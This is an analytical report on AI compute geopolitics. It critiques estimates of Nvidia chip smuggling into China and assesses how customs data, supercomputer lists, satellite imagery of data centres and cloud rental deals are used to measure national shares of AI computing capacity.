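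A simplified version of the calculation takes the middle of each range:

- Supermicro: 75% of 141,000 = 106,000 H100e
- Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 = 56,000 H100e
- The other ten cases: 28,000 H100e
- Total: 190,000 H100e, of which 80% is 152,000

Dividing 152,000 by the detection rate gives the estimate of total smuggling, which is 1.5 million H100e at a rate of 10%, 610,000 at 25%, and 190,000 at 80%. The next table compares that range with the effect of changing each other input while keeping the detection rate at 25%.

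| Input changed | From | To | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 10% | 190,000 to 1.5 million |
| Megaspeed chips that reached China | 0 | 50,000 | 430,000 to 780,000 |
| Supermicro servers that reached China | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion | 490,000 to 720,000 |
| Accuracy of the allegations | 61% | 94% | 460,000 to 710,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e for this method, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone gives almost exactly the same range, so the interval is wide mostly because so little is known about undetected smuggling.

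Using a single detection rate also assumes that undetected cases are similar to detected ones. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 85% of the adjusted total, so a rate of 25% implies six more operations of similar size that nobody has exposed. Big schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones, which would make 25% too low for them. But the public can also learn of a case long after the authorities do. BIS had held Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before prosecutors announced the case, and other cases may be under investigation but not yet public.

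The method is also too sensitive to news. The simplified estimate is about 270,000 H100e without the Supermicro case, and that one indictment more than doubles it, even though the servers had already been shipped. A large discovery should also raise the analyst's estimate of the detection rate, which would offset part of the increase.

Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000 H100e. That is too strong, because its own diversion model gives perhaps a one-in-five chance that the total is lower.

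### Counting sellers in China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so the market there is fairly open. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them.

Grunewald and Fist based their model of smuggling in 2024 on this evidence. They estimated that there were 38 to 150 sellers, roughly half to double the 70 that the Journal found, and that each sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The natural midpoint of such wide ranges is the geometric mean (the square root of the low end times the high end), which is about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips a year per seller.

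75 sellers × 1,560 chips = 117,000 chips

The estimate depends most on how many chips each seller sold. With 75 sellers, the low volume gives about 15,000 chips and the high volume gives 900,000, whereas changing the number of sellers only moves the total between 59,000 and 234,000. News reports averaged only about 200 chips per seller per year, but they also described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800. Smuggling in 2024 could have been small or very large, depending on whether such orders were rare or routine, and the reports don't show which.

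Grunewald and Fist also modelled a second route, in which smugglers run real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia as fronts. They assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40–99% of them. Three fronts that each bought 30,000 and diverted 60% would add 54,000 chips a year. They gave only a 20% chance that this route was in use alongside the first in 2024, because nearly all the reporting was about small resellers. That estimate looks too low if the allegations about Megaspeed are true, since Megaspeed would be the kind of company they modelled.

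Their median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% interval of 17,000 to 772,000. In October 2023 the same researchers had estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if China made a concerted effort. They raised their estimate more than tenfold because of new evidence.

As a separate check, they searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on one of the sites said how many GPUs they had in stock, and the average was about 1,200 for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. Applying these averages to every listing gives 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 GPUs. Some listings are probably fake, several sellers may be offering the same chips, and the largest deals are unlikely to appear on a public website. The figure is therefore better evidence that a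 market exists than of its size.

For 2025, Epoch AI's resale model keeps the 2024 ranges but widens the one for the number of sellers to 20–200. It also allows for much larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the H20 was off the market. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in those months, almost $400 million of it through a single company called Gate of the Era. Epoch AI then assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find, and scales the total up to include the rest.

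The model also requires an assumption about how strongly sellers' volumes are correlated. Drawing each simulated seller's volume independently makes the interval unrealistically narrow, because high and low draws cancel, while using one draw for all sellers makes it unrealistically wide. Epoch AI combines the two approaches and gets a median resale estimate of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

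### Blending the two methods

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the two methods estimate the same number. Epoch AI takes a weighted average of the two methods' random draws, with more weight given to the diversion method, and gets a median of 660,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It says the median is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's.

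The blend's median is higher than that of the diversion method, which has the most weight, and close to that of the resale method. This is a side effect of averaging lopsided distributions. Suppose two methods are each equally likely to give 300,000, 600,000 or 1.5 million. Each has a median of 600,000, but the average of one draw from each has a median of 900,000, because a high draw raises the average more than a low one lowers it.

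Averaging also narrows the interval, because the errors of the two methods partly cancel. This would be justified if the methods were independent, but they share some evidence. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's resale table, and the servers in the Financial Times report may be among those in the Supermicro indictment. An analyst who thought one of the methods was right, without knowing which, would pick each draw from one method or the other instead of averaging them, which would give an interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

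### Three estimates, year by year

ChinaTalk published its own estimate in the same month as Epoch AI. The table gives each median, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Same source | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
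| 2025, H100e | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years, H100e | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist and counted each chip as one H100e. But Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third of the chips were A100s, each worth 0.32 H100e. Correcting the conversion lowers ChinaTalk's total for the two years to about 415,000 H100e.

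Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is 54% higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI estimates 30% more chips, and its average chip is 19% faster because it thinks about half were Blackwells. There is good evidence that many were Blackwells. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after chip on the black market, and the Supermicro indictment alleges that B200 shipments began in April 2025.

After news of the Supermicro case, ChinaTalk also raised its lower bound on smuggling, which increased its median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The increase is smaller than in the simplified diversion calculation because ChinaTalk's model doesn't multiply each new case by four.

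The three estimates share much of their evidence, so their agreement supports them less than agreement between independent estimates would. ChinaTalk uses the Grunewald and Fist figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI's resale model takes its 2024 seller count and most of its volumes from Grunewald and Fist, and both Grunewald and ChinaTalk's author commented on Epoch AI's report before publication. All three estimates depend on a handful of investigations by the same newspapers. Only Epoch AI's diversion method has a largely separate basis, and it depends on the guess about detection. If the typical seller moved far fewer chips than Grunewald and Fist assumed, all three estimates would be too high.

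The totals also depend on the assumption that smuggled chips work as well as legal ones. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service a smuggled cluster that broke down, and that outsiders don't know how well other engineers can repair one.

### The Malaysian trade gap

Customs records can provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors, because every legal shipment should appear both as an export from one country and as an import into another. Epoch AI compared these records in September 2026 and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

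Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. An exporter in Malaysia has good reason to lie, but an importer in China has little, because importing the chips breaks American rules and not Chinese ones. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers bound for another Asian country, which an exporter had declared as computer components, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026).

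Legal trade could also explain some of the gap. Customs offices usually record imports by the country where a product was made, but exports by the shipment's destination. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could therefore appear as Malaysian in China's records and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Malaysia makes a lot of servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has assembled racks in the state of Johor since 2023, and that Supermicro's new capacity there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. The trade category also includes ordinary servers without AI chips. Other causes, such as shipments that cross the border at the end of the year, are probably too small to matter much.

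If all $3.2 billion were smuggled AI servers with as much computing capacity per dollar as those in the Supermicro case, they would amount to about 180,000 H100e. This figure can't be added to the other estimates, because the Supermicro case probably includes some of the same servers. But it makes the bottom of Epoch AI's interval harder to believe, since Malaysia is only one of several routes.

### Purchases and shipments on paper

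C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched public documents for smuggled chips. In Chinese government records, it found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts with suppliers that lacked Nvidia's accreditation. In trade data, it found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

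These cases are better documented than most in newspaper reports, but together they come to less than 1% of the value in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS says its counts almost certainly understate the trade, because it included only chips named in the documents. That is surely right, but the documents don't show whether the true figure is ten or ten thousand times larger.

The price is more informative, because buyers would probably pay far more if smugglers could bring in only a few chips. The universities paid about $30,000 per chip, not far above the normal price of an H100. Grunewald and Fist likewise found that smuggled chips weren't much more expensive in China than legal ones in the United States, and that they arrived within weeks. Epoch AI's sources indicate larger markups, with prices up to double the manufacturer's, which weakens this argument.

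### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors*. C4ADS traced Megaspeed's ownership in 2026 and concluded that its ultimate owners may still have ties to China. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

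The US Commerce Department started investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on site. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has disclosed no charges. Malaysia is examining whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there sent servers abroad. It has found no proof after months of work, and the prime minister has said there is no evidence that the hardware left the country.

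According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, which is a lower standard than proof that diversion took place. The listing limits Megaspeed's future purchases, as do licence rules that took effect on 19 November for high-end AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Neither measure shows where the missing 50,000 chips are.

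Megaspeed said on 12 November that it had hired a US law firm to count all its GPUs, which might show whether any are missing. If the firm finds every chip, the simplified diversion estimate drops from 610,000 to 430,000 H100e. If it confirms that 50,000 went to China, the estimate rises to 780,000. A third possibility is that the chips are in data centres that Nvidia didn't visit and Chinese customers use them over the internet. They would then count as rented computing capacity, not smuggled chips.

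## Locating chips by customs records, site lists and satellite images

Nvidia's sales records identify the buyer but not the building, so they can't show where Megaspeed's missing chips are. To locate chips, researchers use customs records, lists of known data centres, and satellite images. Customs records cover most AI chips but show only which country they are in. Lists and images can link chips to a particular building, but they cover only a small part of the world's capacity.

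### From customs records to national shares

Most AI chips cross at least one border, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and most of the buyers are elsewhere. Customs offices record the value of each shipment under a trade code. An invented country shows how those values become computing capacity:

- The country imports $12 billion of servers in a year and exports $4 billion, so $8 billion stays.
- About a fifth of that is ordinary servers, which leaves $6.4 billion of AI servers.
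- The servers in the Supermicro indictment cost about $18,000 per H100e. At that price, $6.4 billion buys about 360,000 H100e.
- The estimator adds the chips that the country makes and keeps, then divides by the world total.

Assuming the wrong price per H100e can cause large errors. Chinese buyers paid about $80,000 per H100e for H20s, so an estimator who assumed $18,000 per H100e for a shipment of H20s would count more than four times its actual capacity.

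In October 2026, Epoch AI released an explorer that combines customs records with data on domestic production. It is the source of the estimate that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* puts the American share at 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

The yearly figures fit the total. If supply grows about 2.5 times a year, roughly 24% of the capacity supplied since 2022 arrived by the end of 2024, 39% in 2025 and 37% in the first half of 2026:

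0.24 × 61.5% + 0.39 × 72% + 0.37 × 78% ≈ 72%

The 72% therefore mostly reflects the last eighteen months. All other countries' combined share of new compute fell from almost 40% in the early years to 22% in the first half of 2026. China probably accounts for part of the decline, since Nvidia sold hardly any H20s there after April 2025.

The 10% for China is about twice the 5% in Epoch AI's ownership data, probably in large part because the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips from most of the smaller Chinese designers.

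### What customs records get wrong

No trade code covers AI chips alone. The United States has a ten-digit code for GPUs, but many countries report only the first six digits, according to *GPU Market December 2024* (2024). Those six digits cover computer parts in general. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, from the trade-data site OEC, uses the code for processors, which also covers those in phones and cars. World imports under that code fell from $356 billion in 2022 to $304 billion in 2023 while sales of AI chips were rising quickly, so the total is a poor measure of trade in AI chips.

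Re-exports distort the ranking of countries by chip imports. Hong Kong was the largest importer of processors in 2023, ahead of China, Singapore and South Korea, because traders there send the chips on. World Trade Atlas, another trade-data site, warns that its tables don't subtract re-exports. Import records understate US chip use. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calculates in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) that the United States reports only 3% of the world's chip imports, although it uses about a quarter of the world's chips. About a tenth of all chips enter the country inside other products, such as phones and computers.

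AI chips often arrive inside servers that companies assembled in a third country. Mexico accounts for roughly a quarter of American imports of AI-related goods, according to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*. A GPU might travel from Taiwan to a Mexican factory and then, inside a server, to Texas. Adding up each country's imports would count it twice. Subtracting Mexico's exports would solve the problem if both shipments had the same customs code, but the GPU may enter Mexico under the code for computer parts and leave under the code for computers. An estimator who looked only at the code for parts would conclude that Mexico had a very large stock of GPUs.

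These errors matter much more for small trading countries than for the United States. For instance, the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade corresponds to about 180,000 H100e. That is under 1% of the world's capacity but could be a large part of Malaysia's. Customs data are therefore fairly good evidence for the American share and much weaker evidence for Malaysia's or Singapore's.

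### Listing the known supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated national shares from data on individual machines. Its researchers ran automated Google searches, checked existing lists of supercomputers, and looked up each system's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand. They included a system if, when it started operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. They found 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and 225 from before 2019. After dropping doubtful entries, they used 470 to calculate the shares. The United States had about 75% of the total 16-bit performance in March 2025 and China had 15%.

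The researchers estimate that the list covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but they think it is still broadly representative. A random sample of that size would be, but the list includes only publicly known machines. If the researchers found Chinese systems half as often as others, China's true share would be about 26%; if twice as often, about 8%.

Federal Reserve staff (2026), using a version of the data that ran to July 2025, called the Chinese figures lower bounds because coverage is limited and China is generally secretive about its computing infrastructure. The list's compilers concluded that Chinese owners may have become more secretive, but that this hadn't reduced the list's coverage.

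The same list gives China about 40% of the world's capacity in 2022, which is probably too high. The list was smaller then, so a few well-publicised Chinese machines could greatly raise China's share. For example, if China actually had 20% of the world's capacity, and the list covered a quarter of Chinese capacity but a tenth of everyone else's, China's apparent share would be 5 ÷ (5 + 8), or 38%.

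The list's coverage may be uneven. Google hardly publicises its TPUs, so the list misses many of them and understates the American share. Companies also ran only 40% of the listed capacity in 2019 and 80% in 2025, and they are less likely than governments and universities to announce their machines.

The customs data also cast doubt on the 40% figure for China. If the United States received at least 60% of the compute supplied in 2022, China could have received 40% only if no other country got any. The comparison is imperfect because the capacity in place in 2022 also included older chips. Even so, the apparent fall from 40% to 15% is not a sound measure of the effect of export controls.

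More recent versions of the list give the United States a larger share. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* tallied 482 systems from Epoch AI's data and found 77.6% in the United States and 10.8% in China. Sources still cite the older figures, often describing them differently. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, gives 75% and 15% as estimates for 2025–26 and describes the 75% as the share that the United States "controls", although the original study measured only where machines were located.

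### Horinger from above

Satellite images can show whether a data centre is running and roughly how much electricity it can use. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually sits outside the building or on the roof. Epoch AI's researchers count and measure the cooling units and fans to estimate how much heat they can remove. This gives an estimate of the site's IT power, which is the electricity available to servers and networking equipment, excluding cooling.

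The best-documented Chinese example is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks the site from the start of land clearing in October 2023. Only two of the campus's three zones have the dense cooling that AI chips need, so the estimate leaves out the third.

| Date | Main evidence | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
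| May 2026 | Building 4 complete, fans turning, cars parked outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 complete, fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | Local officials recorded Building 2's completion in September | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 under construction | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Moving fans leave coloured smears in the images. In March 2026, Building 4 had cooling towers, but there was no water vapour above them and a crane still stood over the building, so Epoch AI didn't count it yet.

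*China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka about Epoch AI's report, gives the figures behind the calculation. The cooling equipment on Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5 can handle 286 MW. Epoch AI multiplies building capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger district. The result is 217 MW, almost exactly its forecast for when Building 2 opens. The three buildings already running account for 170 MW.

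Epoch AI then estimates from Huawei's sales which chips the company installed, allowing for the delay between sale and use. Its estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. That works out to 1,500 watts per chip, about what a 910C and its share of the other equipment need. If each 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100 and each 910B as 0.34, the total is about 82,000 H100e, close to the published 81,000.

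The 76% figure is weak because it covers a whole district rather than Huawei's buildings specifically. Full racks would raise the estimate to about 107,000 H100e, and half-full ones would lower it to 53,000. Fan speed can also change a capacity estimate by as much as a factor of two, according to Jacobs in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* reports that Epoch AI is 80% confident that the true value lies between 66% and 150% of its estimate. For Horinger, that range would be 53,000 to 122,000 H100e.

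Epoch AI also checked the cooling estimate against the campus's electrical substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). Cooling and other overheads typically add 20–50% to IT power, so 216 MW of IT power would need about 260–320 MW in total. The substation's capacity is within that range. The generators' capacity is somewhat below it, but a company doesn't have to back up everything.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

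SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre in the world. The comparison below uses Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, as updated in August 2026.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 7% |
| H100e per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 | 41% |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 18% |

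Horinger has nearly a fifth of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips do about 2.5 times as much work per watt as Huawei's.

Colossus 2 is also a useful test of the cooling method because its owner, unlike Huawei with Horinger, has published figures in a stock-market filing. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers and estimated that they could support 200 MW, while the filing gave 210 MW for the first group of chips. For the whole site in June 2026, the cooling estimate was about 850 MW, and the filing implied at least 830 MW.

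Estimates for individual sites can still change quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, second to an Amazon site in Indiana. Later that month, Epoch AI ranked it first, at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, which reduces Horinger's capacity to 5.5% of the largest site's. According to Epoch AI, the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the largest site will have about 6.5 million H100e in February 2028, and Horinger's forecast capacity of 141,000 H100e will be about 2% of that.

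Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned 710,000 H100e of Huawei chips at the end of 2025, so Horinger can hold at most about a ninth of them. Outsiders have mostly not found where the rest are, so comparing two sites doesn't show how two countries compare.

### How much of the world the images cover

In November 2025, the 13 American sites that Epoch AI tracked had about 2.5 million H100e, or 15% of the chips delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. (This 15% is the part of the world's compute that Epoch AI had found, though Jacobs describes it as the hidden part.) Coverage rose to 26% by March 2026, or 5.2 million out of 20.2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. By late November, the list had 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts.

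Most of these sites are American, and Epoch AI began with American ones, so the list is a poor basis for estimating national shares. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images in its own data-centre model. But it sells the model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so outsiders can't check its coverage.

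### Sites that don't announce themselves

Some owners of Chinese data centres reveal little about them. The AI developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, but its location is undisclosed. The article relies on a single anonymous source quoted by Bloomberg.

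Customs records can't reveal such a site, because Chinese-made chips don't enter the country as finished chips. A site list could include it only as a rumour. Satellites may well have photographed it, but someone has to know which buildings to examine. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that starts from news reports, satellite images and earlier research, so a site without publicity is easy to miss.

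The site's reported power is also a poor measure of its computing capacity. At Horinger's 476 H100e per megawatt, a full gigawatt would power about 480,000 H100e, more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Chinese companies can put up buildings much faster than Chinese chipmakers can fill them, so most of the site is probably still empty.

Researchers know the location of the Galaxy campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, but the two internet companies it serves are unnamed. SemiAnalysis visited in September and reported that the first 120 MW were complete, with 800 MW planned by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. The completed 120 MW would support about 57,000 H100e with chips like Horinger's, or about 140,000 with smuggled Blackwells, and images of the cooling equipment would not show which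 chips were installed.

### Counting data centres by power

For *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) compiled a much larger list from public sources. It covers 9,946 data centres of all kinds and gives their capacity in electricity instead of chips. They found that AI-oriented sites had 13.8 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, of which 9.2 gigawatts (67%) was in the United States.

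Identifying the AI sites was the hard part. The researchers found direct evidence of AI use, such as GPUs or purpose-built halls, for 181 entries. They then trained a machine-learning model on the features these sites shared, including power, rack density and liquid cooling, and used it to find similar ones. They sensibly did not treat missing evidence as proof that a site had no AI. But the model can classify a building only if there is public information about it.

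The estimated total for 2024 electricity use is 57.2 terawatt-hours, with a simulated range of 54.8 to 59.1. That range is far too narrow because the simulation varies factors such as how heavily operators use each site, but doesn't account for mistakes about which sites are for AI or for sites missing from the catalogue.

The forecast for China suggests that many sites are missing. Xie and colleagues expect China to have 2.5 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2030, 5% of the world total, compared with 73% for the United States. The planned capacities of Z.ai's site, Galaxy and Horinger already total about 2.15 gigawatts. The forecast discounts projects that developers may not finish, but three sites seem unlikely to make up most of China's AI capacity in 2030.

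The United States therefore probably has less than 67% of the power, but it could still have more than 67% of the computing capacity, because American sites get more computing from each megawatt.

### Other countries

The table compares the shares from each method. The figure for China's electricity use is an upper limit calculated from the emissions Xie and colleagues report.

| Source | What it measures | United States | China | Everyone else |
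|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Compute supplied from 2022 to mid-2026, from customs and production data | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 16-bit performance of listed systems, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Visuals for Humans | 16-bit performance of 482 listed systems | 78% | 11% | 12% |
| Xie and colleagues | Electricity used by AI-oriented sites, 2024 | 66% | at most 10% | at least 23% |

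The methods agree fairly well on the United States but differ by a factor of two on the rest of the world. Lists of supercomputers probably miss many ordinary cloud sites outside the United States and China. The electricity figure is probably too high, because it includes data centres that also do work other than AI.

MUFG's chart puts the European Union's share below 5%. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Britain, Germany and Japan, once leading supercomputing countries, now have only marginal shares. Xie and colleagues expect British AI data centres to use 28 times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024, but this would raise their share of the world total from about 0.5% to only 3%.

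**Asia outside China.** Japan's share is small in every source that mentions it, and none gives a precise current figure. Xie and colleagues expect AI electricity use to grow about eightfold in Malaysia and tenfold in India by 2030, but by only 58% in Singapore. Epoch AI's site list includes two data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. Chinese companies rent much of the capacity in Southeast Asia, so it isn't necessarily available to local companies.

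**The Gulf.** Most of the Gulf's computing capacity is still only planned. A chart on Voronoi, a site for sharing data graphics, nevertheless ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world with more than 23 million H100e, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. The chart lists only about 188,000 chips there, so each one would have to be as fast as 120 H100s.

The 23 million figure probably came from a 2025 Epoch AI list of planned and existing systems. Two entries make up nearly all of it: a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, at 20 million H100e, and a one-gigawatt project called Stargate UAE, at 2.5 million. Stargate UAE is part of the Abu Dhabi campus, so the chart appears to count it twice. Saudi Arabia's third place, with 7 million H100e, likewise matches three planned projects, and South Korea's fourth place matches one such project.

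## Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

When a Chinese company rents an Nvidia chip in Malaysia, Nvidia's accounts record a sale to somebody else, customs records list the chip in Malaysia, and satellite images of the building don't show who is using the chip. To estimate how much compute Chinese companies rent, analysts have to identify the tenants or rule out the chips that others must be using.

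### From chip owner to tenant

A typical rental involves four kinds of company. The chip owner buys the servers. A data-centre operator provides the building, electricity and cooling. A cloud seller rents out time on the servers, and a tenant uses them. The chip owner and the cloud seller are often the same company, as with Oracle. But sellers also rent capacity from other companies and resell it. Microsoft, for example, gets some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI.

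The best-documented operator is DayOne, a Singapore company that began as the international arm of GDS, a Shanghai data-centre company. DayOne rents out space, power and cooling by the megawatt, and its customers install their own servers, according to 杨 (2026), *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The contracts usually last 10 to 15 years, and the customer pays whether or not it uses the space. DayOne therefore knows who rents its halls, but a customer that is a cloud company may be renting the chips to someone else.

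In October 2026 DayOne applied to list its shares in New York and disclosed figures about its customers. An unnamed technology company with a leading short-form video platform brought in 69.2% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times' *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO*. The Information identified that company as ByteDance, according to 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026). Oracle was the second-largest customer, with about 15%. Because Oracle rents chips to ByteDance in Johor, some of that 15% may come indirectly from ByteDance.

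These figures are a poor guide to how many AI chips ByteDance uses. By September, it had booked 838 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland. Filling all of it with Blackwell chips at the density of Colossus 2 would provide about 980,000 H100e. But DayOne had only 962 megawatts running for all its customers, out of 2.3 gigawatts booked. 杨 also reports that ByteDance's share is for video and e-commerce, which need a lot of ordinary servers as well.

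Most operators and cloud sellers are private companies that don't have to tell investors anything, and the large listed ones don't report how much they rent to Chinese customers. DayOne's prospectus is unusually informative, but DayOne withheld the names of its main customer and of two customers that the US Department of War has designated as "Chinese military companies". Intermediaries make tenants even harder to identify. For instance, Megaspeed was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia from the operator Bridge Data Centres, according to ChinaTalk.

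### Adding up the known deals

ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of rented compute starts from a list of deals that journalists and researchers have found. The largest source of uncertainty is the cluster that Oracle built for ByteDance in Johor. Other entries cover Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres that appears in tender documents and news reports. Each entry has a range, which is narrow where someone has confirmed the number of GPUs, as for the Chinese company INF Tech. A Monte Carlo simulation adds up the entries and multiplies the sum by a factor that allows for undiscovered deals. The median is 1.03 million H100 equivalents (H100e), and the range is 600,000 to 1.8 million.

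Estimating the number of chips from a news report can be difficult even when the deal is public. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 38,000 H100e, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A month earlier, the more powerful B300 rented for $4.55 an hour, according to an index cited in Bloomberg's *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, published in The Business Times. At that price, the $80,000 Tencent agreed to pay per chip would cover about two years, but the Carnegie Endowment says typical contracts in the region last five to seven. Tencent must have got a large discount or a short contract. An analyst who knew only the $1.2 billion and assumed a five-year contract at the market price would have estimated about 6,000 chips instead of 15,000.

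Like the detection rate for smuggling, the multiplier for undiscovered deals is uncertain because nobody knows how much is missing. For example, if the known deals come to 700,000 H100e and reporters have found 90% of rented compute, the total is about 780,000. If they have found half, it is 1.4 million. Renting was legal, so companies had less reason to hide it than smugglers do, and the largest clusters are hard to keep secret. Small customers are much easier to miss. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that tried to get restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

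### Subtracting everyone else's chips

Another method takes the world's total stock of chips and subtracts those that others are known to use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) combines this method with a count of reported deals.

| Step | Million H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 |
| After removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips | 16 |
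| After removing the chips that leading US labs use at cloud companies | 11 |
| After narrowing down the buyers that Epoch AI doesn't name | 9 |

King's upper bound of 9 million is so high because it counts every chip unless there is a reason to exclude it. It includes chips that Google and Microsoft use for their own products, and chips that banks, universities and start-ups rent. Epoch AI can't say how the hyperscalers divide their chips between their own work and their cloud customers, so there are no good figures for removing them.

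Better data on the leading labs wouldn't change the upper bound much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had about 4.5 million H100e between them at the end of 2025, close to the 5 million that King removed. The upper bound would rise only to about 11 million if all three labs were at the low end of the interval, and fall only to about 7.5 million if they were all at the high end.

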